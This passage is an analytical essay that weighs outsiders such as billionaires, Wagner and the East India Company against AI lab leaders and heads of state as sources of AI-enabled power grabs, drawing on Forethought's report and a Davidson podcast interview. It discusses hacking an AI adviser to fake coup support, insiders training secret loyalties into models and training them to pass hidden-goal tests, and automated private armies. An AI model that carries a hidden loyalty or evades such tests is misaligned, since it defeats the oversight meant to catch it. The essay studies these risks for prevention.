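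AI could weaken this power. A drone that recognises and follows its target with onboard software needs no connection for the last part of its flight, and no provider can switch that software off. But an army that relied on AI in distant data centres would need a network to reach it, and whoever owned the network could cut soldiers off from their AI, even if another company had made the model.

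## Firms with their own armies: the East India Company and Wagner

A few firms have commanded their own soldiers, whereas Musk can disconnect Ukraine's soldiers from Starlink but cannot give them orders. The East India Company, an English trading firm, used its army to conquer much of India and ruled there for about a century. Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, sent its men towards Moscow in June 2023 and called them back within about a day.

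### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. A 1661 charter let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. For its first century and a half, the Company mostly traded from fortified coastal posts and kept few troops.

In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's forces in Bengal, defeated the province's ruler at Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 men and his opponent perhaps 50,000. But Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, and Mir Jafar's troops stayed out of the battle.

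The Company won again at Buxar in 1764, this time against an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The next year the emperor gave it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Although he had little choice, his grant gave the Company a legal claim to the obedience of existing tax officials, who at first did most of the collecting. Roughly 30 million people lived in Bengal, and Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year.

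The Company then used Indian taxes to pay the soldiers who conquered more of India, so it no longer depended on anyone in London for their wages. By about 1800 it had roughly 200,000 troops, most of them Indians under British officers.

### How Parliament took control

The British government was slow to restrain the Company. Letters between London and Calcutta took about half a year each way, and many members of Parliament owned shares in the Company. It kept demanding taxes during the Bengal famine of 1770, which may have killed millions of people. By 1772 it was in financial trouble and asking the government for a loan, which gave ministers a chance to restrain it.

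Parliament attached conditions through the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general with a council, set up a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about government and war in India. Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further and created a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's political and military decisions. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown.

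Parliament could do this because the Company's directors, shareholders and charter were all in Britain. An outsider who conquers a foreign country can therefore still be subject to the government at home. But Parliament took 85 years from its first act to complete the takeover, and Indians still had no vote on who ruled them. The Company had already achieved dominance over them, and that dominance passed to the Crown.

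### An army on the state's payroll

Wagner never had revenue like the East India Company's from Bengal. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a businessman whose catering firm, Concord, fed the Russian army. His mercenaries fought in Syria, Africa and Ukraine, and in December 2022 the US government estimated that he had 50,000 men in Ukraine, most of them convicts.

Three days after the mutiny, Vladimir Putin said the state had "fully funded" Wagner. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reports that the government paid 86.3 billion roubles in wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023, and set aside another 110.2 billion for insurance. The two sums total about $2.2 billion at the exchange rates used in OCCRP's *Kremlin Confirms Putin's Meeting with Exiled Rebel Prigozhin*. Concord received a further 80 billion roubles in one year for feeding the army, according to TASS's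 *Putin says Wagner group fully financed by Russian government*. Putin wanted to make Prigozhin look ungrateful, and Wagner also earned money in Africa, so "fully" may be an exaggeration.

The state supplied weapons as well as money. Euromaidan Press' *Putin acknowledges that Russian state fully funded Wagner Group* notes that Wagner extensively used the Russian army's heavy equipment and aircraft. Prigozhin complained for months that the defence ministry was withholding ammunition from his men. The ministry then ordered all irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023, which would have ended his control of Wagner.

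### The march on Moscow

On 23 June Prigozhin accused the ministry of striking a Wagner base and announced a "march for justice". The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, wrote in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 23, 2023* that he wanted to force out the ministry's leaders. His targets were the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov.

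The institute's analysts reconstructed the next day's events largely from videos posted online. Most of this timeline comes from Stepanenko, Hird and colleagues (2023), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 24, 2023*. The midday entry relies on unnamed Kremlin sources cited by the Russian news site Meduza, as reported by Bailey, Wolkov and colleagues (2023) in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 25, 2023*.

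| Moscow time, 24 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Early hours | Wagner surrounds the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don; Prigozhin demands to see Shoigu and Gerasimov |
| Morning | Putin condemns the rebellion as treason on television |
| About 10:30 | Video shows Wagner entering the Voronezh region, where Russian personnel at a checkpoint surrender |
| Midday | Prigozhin tries to reach Putin's office; Putin refuses to speak to him |
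| Early afternoon | Wagner reaches the Lipetsk region; Russian forces start digging up the motorway |
| Nearly 18:00 | Wagner is about 330 km south of Moscow |
| Evening | The Kremlin announces a deal; Prigozhin orders his men back to camp |

Other accounts put Wagner closer to the capital. Midttun (2023), in *Russo-Ukrainian War. Day 486*, puts it 200 km away, but Stepanenko and colleagues found no video of Wagner nearer than 330 km. On the way, Wagner shot down several aircraft and killed at least 13 airmen.

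Russian military bloggers estimated that the force on the road had up to 4,000 men. They later counted more than 1,000 vehicles in four columns, mostly unarmoured trucks, cars and buses. Bailey and colleagues judged that this force would have struggled to occupy Moscow or to fight the regular army for long.

### What became of Prigozhin and Wagner

Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered the deal. Prigozhin would move to Belarus, the authorities would drop the charges against him and his men, and some of the fighters would sign contracts with the ministry. International Crisis Group (2023) describes hard bargaining that continued almost until Wagner was ready to enter the capital.

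Prigozhin's plane landed in Belarus on 27 June. Two days later he and his commanders met Putin in the Kremlin for nearly three hours. According to Putin's spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2023), the commanders pledged loyalty and Putin offered them further work.

On 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, a plane crash north-west of Moscow killed Prigozhin and everyone else on board, including Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied. Some Wagner fighters joined units under the defence ministry or the national guard. The ministry took over much of Wagner's business in Africa through a new force, the Africa Corps.

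Prigozhin faced an extreme version of the commitment problem that a lab's patron faces. The state had a reason to keep its promises to him while his troops were marching, but he had to send them back to camp before he could collect.

### Why soldiers join a coup

Wagner was far weaker than the Russian army, but many successful coups start with a small force. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh uses a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why some coups succeed. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

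An officer who hears that a coup has begun usually can't tell who is winning, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. Suppose he would lose ten units by backing a coup that fails, five by opposing one that succeeds, and nothing by being on the winning side. He does better to join if he thinks the chance of success is above two-thirds. So an officer who hates the government would still stay loyal if he put the chance at 60%, and one who rather likes it would join if he put it at 80%. His estimate depends mostly on what he thinks other officers will do, and their estimates depend partly on what they think he will do.

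The plotters therefore have to make success look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Davidson, who finds the theory fairly compelling, told AXRP that plotters usually seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. They avoid wild exaggeration and occupy important buildings so that the claim looks true. Sometimes they call the top commanders together and declare that everybody present has already agreed. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others have agreed. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because those who prefer it face danger in finding out that they agree with one another.

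Singh also found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A general can call such a meeting and expect people to believe him, but a company's owner has no place in the chain of command.

### What Wagner failed to make soldiers believe

Prigozhin achieved part of what the theory requires. The national guard exists to put down internal threats, but Stepanenko and colleagues saw no sign that it ever fought Wagner. Chechen units claimed to be on their way but never fought it either. Many armed people apparently preferred to wait, which was sensible while the outcome was uncertain.

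But almost nobody joined him. He attacked Shoigu and Gerasimov but avoided criticising Putin, so an officer who wanted a new government had no rival leader to support. He held a headquarters and appeared on video with a deputy defence minister and a senior intelligence general, but neither man publicly backed him. By the end of the morning, Putin had told the country that he was still in charge and would punish the rebels. The governor of Kursk, whose region had worked with Wagner, publicly called on Prigozhin to stop. Each statement gave officers another reason to expect him to lose. According to Meduza, Prigozhin changed his mind about his prospects when he saw that the army was not joining him.

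Some analysts think Prigozhin was never attempting a coup. CEPA, an American research centre, argues that he wanted to renegotiate his contract with the state, which would explain why he made no claim to power. He would still have faced the coordination problem, because the strength of his threat depended on how likely other units were to join him or refuse to stop him.

At Plassey, the East India Company had an ally inside the opposing army. Clive had offered the throne of Bengal in advance to Mir Jafar, a senior commander who could keep a large part of that army out of the fight. Prigozhin seems to have had no such ally in the Russian military.

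AI could help plotters with the announcements. They could forge a video of the generals pledging support, or hundreds of messages that seem to come from neighbouring units. But if forgeries are common, officers may stop believing any broadcasts, which would make coups harder. Forethought imagines a stronger method, in which plotters hack an AI adviser that most of an army's officers rely on, so that it tells them all at once that the coup already has broad support. An outsider would need exceptional hacking tools to do this.

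### Building an army of machines

What soldiers expect would matter much less to someone with enough machines to defeat them. Today, building a private army takes so many people and so much time that a government would notice it and shut it down long before it became dangerous. Forethought's report argues that AI could remove both obstacles, allowing a rapid, secret build-up of automated weapons. A single project's AI might do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could manufacture the weapons with no human workers to report it.

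In the report's illustration, an AI company automates its own research and then physical work. It takes in trillions of dollars and openly builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital.

The plan has four main requirements, and outsiders are not equally far from all of them.

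| Requirement | Outsider | Frontier developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access to far stronger AI | No, unless an insider shares it | Yes, by default | Only by taking control of a lab's work |
| Factories | Yes, if he is an industrialist | Few so far | Yes, mainly through contractors |
| Materials | Civilian parts, but few explosives | Much the same as an outsider | Yes |
| Concealment | Behind a civilian business | Behind a civilian business | Behind military secrecy |

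Some outsiders could meet the need for factories more easily than a lab could. A billionaire who makes cars or electronics already has buildings, machine tools and suppliers, while most labs have software and computers. Robot labour might also be affordable. Forethought relays a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 10,000 of them around the clock would cost about $1.6 billion a year at the first price and less than $90 million at the second. But current robots cannot match people at most factory work, so for now the billionaire would still need employees, who would see what they were making.

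Materials are harder to get. Anyone can buy motors, batteries and cameras in bulk, but governments license explosives and military components. Wagner had 50,000 men and still had to ask Russia's defence ministry for shells. A lab would face the same restrictions unless it had a defence contract or its AI designed weapons that needed only ordinary parts.

The company in Forethought's illustration hides what its factories could make, but not the factories themselves. A manufacturer of delivery drones could do the same. Wagner's example suggests that even a visible build-up may not be stopped, because a government can fail to act on warning signs. US and Western intelligence officials saw Wagner collecting equipment and ammunition for several weeks before its mutiny, according to a CNN report cited by Bailey and colleagues, yet the Kremlin seemed surprised.

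The remaining requirement is exclusive access to superior AI, which an outsider cannot arrange for himself. A billionaire could run thousands of open-weight agents, but the army's contractors could run the same models. He also needs superior AI to meet the other requirements. Without it, he has no better weapons than the army's, no robots to replace workers who might reveal the plan, and no way to finish before somebody investigates. The plan is uncertain even for those with the best AI because, as Davidson told the AXRP podcast, it depends heavily on what superhuman AI could achieve with fairly little physical equipment.

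Forethought therefore recommends that governments closely supervise AI-enabled weapons research once it becomes powerful enough, and that private companies never pursue it alone. Such a rule would restrain labs and industrialists, but it would do less to stop a president or general from abusing military purchasing to build a personal guard, which the report also considers possible.

### Have cheap drones changed this already?

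Cheap drones might already make this possible without superhuman AI. In Ukraine, drones that cost a few hundred dollars routinely destroy armoured vehicles worth millions. At $500 each, 100,000 of them would cost $50 million, a small expense for a billionaire. They can also be hard to detect. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases.

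States buy drones too, and their larger budgets usually let them buy many more. Ukraine alone made more than a million in 2024. Armies also have jammers, interceptors and trained pilots. The operation against the Russian bases took a state's intelligence service about 18 months to prepare.

This reply is weaker for a surprise attack, because the state can then use only the forces it has nearby and ready. Russia had a huge army in June 2023, but nearly all of it was in Ukraine, and Wagner drove hundreds of kilometres through almost undefended territory. An outsider with a few thousand drones might do terrible damage to a government in the first hours of an attack. He would then be in Prigozhin's position, with a small force near the capital and an army waiting to see who would win. Killing ministers with drones would not make the army's officers expect to end up under his command.

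The danger is greater in a poor country, where an outsider might outspend the army and no larger force would be returning to help it. The East India Company grew in similar conditions, as the Mughal Empire was breaking up and its provinces were fighting one another. Even in those conditions, cheap drones would have replaced only some of the Company's soldiers. Its rule also depended on Mir Jafar's betrayal of the Nawab of Bengal and the Mughal emperor's grant of the right to collect taxes.

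## How outsiders compare with lab leaders, heads of state and armies

Outsiders are hard to rank as one group because they differ so much. For example, Wagner commanded an army, while Cursor was a customer with a contract. The table compares the ten cases.

| Case | What the outsider had | What it lacked | Who could stop it | What capable AI would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Money and several AI suppliers | Control of the models it sold | Its suppliers, if they acted together | Would raise the cost of losing access |
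| A billionaire with open-weight models | Thousands of agents that no developer can switch off | The best models and any public office | Governments, and suppliers of chips and power | Better agents, but for opponents too |
| OpenAI's donors, directors and investors | Money, votes or computing power | Day-to-day control of the lab | Executives and staff | Staff could no longer resist by leaving |
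| Technology donors in the 2026 midterms | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Enough voters willing to switch | Voters, rival donors and courts | Cheaper persuasion for every side |
| Bidzina Ivanishvili | A fortune equal to two-fifths of GDP | Public office, until he won an election | Voters in 2012, but few people now | Cheaper surveillance and less need for aides |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Money, scientists and devoted members | Competence, and authority over non-members | The police | Secret expert advice, but less practical help |
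| The Gülen movement | Followers in the police, courts and army | Control over appointments | The elected government | Little, until the state automated its offices |
| Palantir | Software that connects a state's records | Authority over what the state does | Its government clients | Could make it indispensable or easy to replace |
| Starlink and Starshield | A satellite network without an equal | Command of troops | The US government and, in time, rival networks | Less need for a connection if drones steer themselves |
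| The East India Company and Wagner | Soldiers and, in the Company's case, taxes | Independence from the state at home | Parliament, after decades; the Kremlin, within months | Machines could replace soldiers |

Of these outsiders, only Ivanishvili and the East India Company came to dominate a society. Voters gave Ivanishvili control of a government, and the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to tax Bengal, so existing officials had a legal reason to obey them. Most of the others never had such authority. Gülen's followers held offices, but Erdoğan could dismiss them. Ivanishvili and the Company also faced weak opposition, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from their own resources.

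The ten cases include two successes, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate because they illustrate different routes to power and are not a random sample. Many outsiders who try to dominate a country also probably fail too early for anyone to write about them.

AI would mostly give these outsiders more labour, which was rarely what they needed most. Private armies are an exception, because machines could do the work of soldiers. Even then, the owner would need much better AI than the regular army had. A movement like Gülen's could also gain a great deal if the state let software make its decisions, though the state would have to make that choice itself.

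No AI supplier stopped any of these outsiders, although OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor. When outsiders were stopped, it was usually by employees, voters, police officers or heads of state. AI could weaken employees and police officers as checks by doing their work, which would probably help heads of state more than outsiders.

### Who has founded dictatorships

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz introduced a much larger sample, covering 280 autocratic regimes, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), they report how dictatorships began between 1946 and 2010.

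| How the dictatorship began | Share | Who usually took power |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 45% | Military officers |
| Foreign imposition, including colonial handovers | 16% | A group that the foreign power preferred |
| Elected leaders ended fair competition | 15% | The party already in government |
| Insurgency | 14% | An armed movement |
| Popular uprising | 5% | Opposition leaders or officers |
| Rule change within an autocracy | 5% | Part of the existing elite |

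Military officers and people already in government founded 65% of these dictatorships. Insurgencies and uprisings, the routes most open to outsiders, account for at most 19%, and some uprisings ended with an officer in charge. Insurgents have rarely succeeded against a democracy.

The historical precedent for billionaires is even weaker. Geddes and colleagues write that military officers and civilians organised in parties establish most modern dictatorships. Officers do not usually seize power on behalf of the rich, and seem to act in their own interests. *Autocratic Seizures of Power*, a chapter of the same book, finds no support for the theory that elites' fear of redistribution motivates coups. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) list military governments that redistributed wealth, such as Peru's between 1968 and 1980.

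A small group can seize power if its members hold the right positions. Muammar Gaddafi took over Libya in 1969 with a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, according to the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse in Majalla's review of the book *Paths to Power*. But Gaddafi was an army officer, and a businessman with the same resources would presumably have failed.

These figures are a poor guide to a world with very capable AI. No lab leader founded a dictatorship between 1946 and 2010 because frontier labs did not exist, so dismissing outsiders on the record alone would mean dismissing lab leaders too. People worry about lab leaders because of what they expect AI to change, and some of the same changes could help outsiders. Geddes and colleagues write that individuals lack the resources to overthrow a government and that "only groups can do it". That could become false, at least for individuals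 who control enough loyal AI workers.

The categories also cannot show how many founders began without an office, because they are based on the final step towards dictatorship. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, went to prison, and won the presidency in 1998. Geddes and her co-authors count his regime among those led by elected leaders who ended fair competition. If their data continued to 2026 and they judged Georgia a dictatorship, they would probably put Ivanishvili in the same category, since he won a competitive election first.

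Most of the dictatorships in the data also did not replace democracies. Only 30% did, while 42% replaced another dictatorship and 26% followed foreign rule. Grzymala-Busse points out that the data end in 2010, just as the erosion of democracies was speeding up. On AXRP, Davidson said that mature democracies still seem well protected against military coups but much less so against elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power. The historical figures therefore probably overstate the risk of a military coup in a rich democracy and understate the risk of a takeover by an elected leader.

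### Davidson's estimate and a survey of experts

When Daniel Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". His estimate of the chance that AI systems themselves take over was about the same.

Davidson thinks several of the conditions for a coup are fairly likely. He expects very few companies to build superintelligent AI, sees few effective checks on their chief executives, and thinks those executives will probably want somewhat more power than they have. He gives the example of Musk changing the instructions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views Musk liked.

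He is less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that it would work. If two such uncertain steps each had a 40% chance, the chance of both would be 16%, which he considers roughly consistent with his 10% estimate. He then wonders whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either a lab or the executive branch.

His calculation includes only those two routes. He didn't estimate the risk from outsiders, so his 10% can't be used to compare them with lab leaders or presidents. He also gave no date by which the coup would happen.

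*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that covered a broader danger. In late 2025, the researchers ran a three-round Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, saw one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The study covered 24 risks, including "power centralization", which the researchers defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, and so increasing inequality.

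The experts, on average, estimated an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk. One expert said that AI developers are often best placed to capture the benefits of AI, which makes their advantage hard to reverse. When the researchers asked everyone to choose three main concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

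The 18% refers to catastrophic outcomes, which need not involve a coup. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, killed more than a million people, or caused comparable damage to something like democracy. A company that became extremely rich at other people's expense might meet that standard without controlling any government. The researchers warn that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

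The experts did not say who would end up with the power. The definition emphasizes people with access to powerful AI, which fits lab leaders best but could include a billionaire who runs thousands of agents. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but it provides little evidence about which group is most likely to get it.

### One person's chances and a group's chances

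A typical lab leader could be far more dangerous than a typical billionaire even if billionaires as a group were nearly as dangerous as lab leaders. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five lab leaders has a 1% chance of coming to dominate a country, and each of 3,000 billionaires has a 0.001% chance. The chance that someone in the group succeeds would then be about 5% for lab leaders and 3% for billionaires.

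Suppose each of five lab leaders has a 1% chance of gaining dominance, each of 3,000 billionaires has a 0.001% chance, and all the chances are independent. The chance that at least one lab leader succeeds is then about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵), and the chance that at least one billionaire does is about 3% (1 − 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰). Each lab leader is a thousand times as likely to succeed as each billionaire, but the lab leaders as a group are only about 1.7 times as likely to produce a success. The billionaires' combined chance would rise to about 5.8%, above that of the lab leaders, if each had a 0.002% chance, and would fall to 0.3% if each had a 0.0001% chance. Nobody can estimate such small chances accurately enough to know which of these figures is right.

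The independence assumption means that one person's success or failure gives no information about anyone else's. This is unrealistic because the same developments would affect many people at once. An AI model that allowed one billionaire to seize power would probably help others too, and a law that stopped one might also stop the others.

Suppose billionaires can seize power only if AI develops in a way that favours them, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it does. If each billionaire would then have a 0.01% chance of success, each one's overall chance is still 0.001%, but the group's total falls from 3% to 2.6%. If the favourable development has only a one-in-a-hundred chance, and each billionaire would then have a 0.1% chance, the total falls below 1%. Lab leaders also depend on shared conditions. If favourable conditions have a one-in-ten chance, and each leader would then have a 10%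 chance, their total is 4.1% instead of 4.9%.

Competition has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. If only one person could succeed, each group's chance would be the sum of its members' chances, which is 5% for the lab leaders and 3% for the billionaires.

Billionaires also differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. Thirty people with a 0.1% chance each would produce almost the same 3% total as 3,000 people with a 0.001% chance each. The thirty might own satellite networks, national media or half the industry of a poor country. A government could watch thirty people fairly easily, but it could not watch every billionaire without becoming a danger itself.

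A person's chance of gaining dominance depends partly on whether they would try. Filan suggested that lab leaders have comfortable lives and would hesitate to stage a coup with an AI that might secretly have its own goals. Davidson was not convinced, because a leader who already thought the AI was safe enough to sell might not think using it in a coup was much riskier. Filan's point might also apply to successful billionaires, but much less to someone like Asahara, who expected the world to end. Among many thousands of outsiders, a few are likely to be unusually reckless, though recklessness may also make them less competent.

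### Outsiders who gain a position or a partner

Like the historical data, the usual ranking can miss outsiders, because successful ones often take office or gain control of a lab before they seize power. A government deciding whom to supervise this year can reasonably concentrate on people who already hold office or control a lab. But to judge who might dominate the country in twenty years, it also has to consider people who could later do either.

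Whether an outsider has time to win an election or build a lab depends on how quickly AI develops. Ivanishvili became prime minister about a year after announcing a political party, and Musk founded xAI five years after leaving OpenAI's board. If AI research suddenly produced three years of progress in four months, as Davidson thinks possible, an outsider would have almost no time to do either. They would have to do so before the acceleration began, when it would be less obvious which lab or office mattered most.

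An outsider could also ally with a head of state. This could make a seizure of power more likely, but the ruler would probably control the result and could drop the outsider afterwards, as Erdoğan dropped Gülen's followers. Such alliances are therefore a better reason to raise the estimated risk from heads of state than to rank outsiders as the greater risk.

Outsiders affect how to prevent a seizure of power, because investigators who watched only ministers and generals could miss the supplier or donor who made the plan possible. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several providers and that different labs supply the underlying models. That would make it harder for either a president or a contractor to control all of an army's AI through one company.

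An outsider could also partner with a lab employee. Davidson thinks the people best placed to give a model a secret loyalty may be those who run the last stages of training, when a lab shapes the model's personality and goals. Their job would be easier if the staff who test for hidden goals helped them, or if they could see the tests and train the model to pass them. Within an army, he would look at the people who buy and set up the AI software. An outsider might recruit such employees with money or a shared cause, without approaching a chief executive.

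These employees far outnumber lab leaders, which gives an outsider more possible accomplices but also more people who could report the plan. Forethought recommends splitting the work between teams and having several people review the code used in training. If labs did this well, an outsider would have to recruit several people, and each attempt to recruit someone could expose the plan.

### Counting small countries

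The strongest reason to rank outsiders higher is that they can gain dominance in a small country. A ranking that covers only the US government and the leading AI companies leaves out outsiders like Ivanishvili.

Davidson considers the United States the most important case. One reason, given in Forethought's report, is that whoever seized power in the country leading AI development might go on to control the rest of the world. Davidson told AXRP that a dictator in a less powerful country would matter much less to someone concerned mainly with humanity's very long-term future. But he said the takeover would still be awful for the people living there, and that the dictator might make his rule permanent through a deal with a country like the United States.

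The ranking therefore depends on whether it measures the chance that one person controls most of the world or the chance that someone comes to dominate any country. Outsiders in small countries hardly affect the first but affect the second much more, because there are many countries in which a rich person or a disciplined movement could matter.

But AI could also help the heads of state of small countries. Davidson thinks autocratic rulers are already at least halfway to seizing power, since they have removed many of the checks on themselves. He named China and Russia, but the same reasoning applies to small autocracies. Most lab leaders work in the United States or China, so counting every country should make outsiders look more likely to gain dominance relative to lab leaders, but not necessarily more likely than heads of state.

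### Does sharing AI help outsiders?

Forethought wants labs to share their most capable AI so that no single executive or official has exclusive use of it. This could also give outsiders better AI. Forethought recognises that reducing the risk of coups this way conflicts with keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists or foreign enemies, and it recommends different rules for different capabilities.

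| Capability | Who Forethought thinks should have it | Likely effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | A limited group, overseen by several government bodies | Little direct help, except to military contractors |
| Hacking | First those who secure critical systems, then others | Owners of important infrastructure may get it early |
| AI research | Lab employees and auditors | More people whom an outsider could try to recruit |
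| Strategy and general office work | Usually everyone | More help for outsiders and for their opponents |

Sharing strategic advice seems the least worrying, since an outsider's opponents would get it too. But Forethought notes that a few people could still have an advantage if they controlled most of the computing power needed for the best results. Public access would then reduce a lab leader's advantage over a billionaire, but the billionaire would still be far ahead of a local newspaper.

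Hacking capabilities are more dangerous to share, even if defenders get them first, as the partners in Project Glasswing did. Hadshar argues that wider sharing doesn't have to increase the risk of catastrophic misuse if the models' safeguards are good enough, but that is hard to achieve with open-weight models.

Wide access probably raises the risk from outsiders somewhat, but it can still reduce the total risk. In the example with independent chances, lab leaders had a 4.9% chance as a group and billionaires had a 3% chance. If wide access halved the lab leaders' chance, the sum of the two risks would fall unless the billionaires' chance rose by more than about four-fifths. Someone would accept a larger increase if they thought a lab leader's dictatorship would be worse because it could spread from the leading AI country to the rest of the world.

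Forethought suggests that labs share dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups instead of keeping the capabilities secret or publishing them. These groups would include auditors, legislators from every major party and, for some capabilities, foreign governments and journalists. Several groups would also monitor how the capabilities were used. An outsider could try to gain access through one group, such as a party that depended on his donations, but the others would have the same capabilities and might notice.

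Measures against one group can strengthen another. Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Similarly, heavy restrictions on who may buy or download AI would make it harder for a billionaire or a sect to obtain capable models, but would leave those models with the lab leaders and heads of state whom Forethought considers most dangerous.
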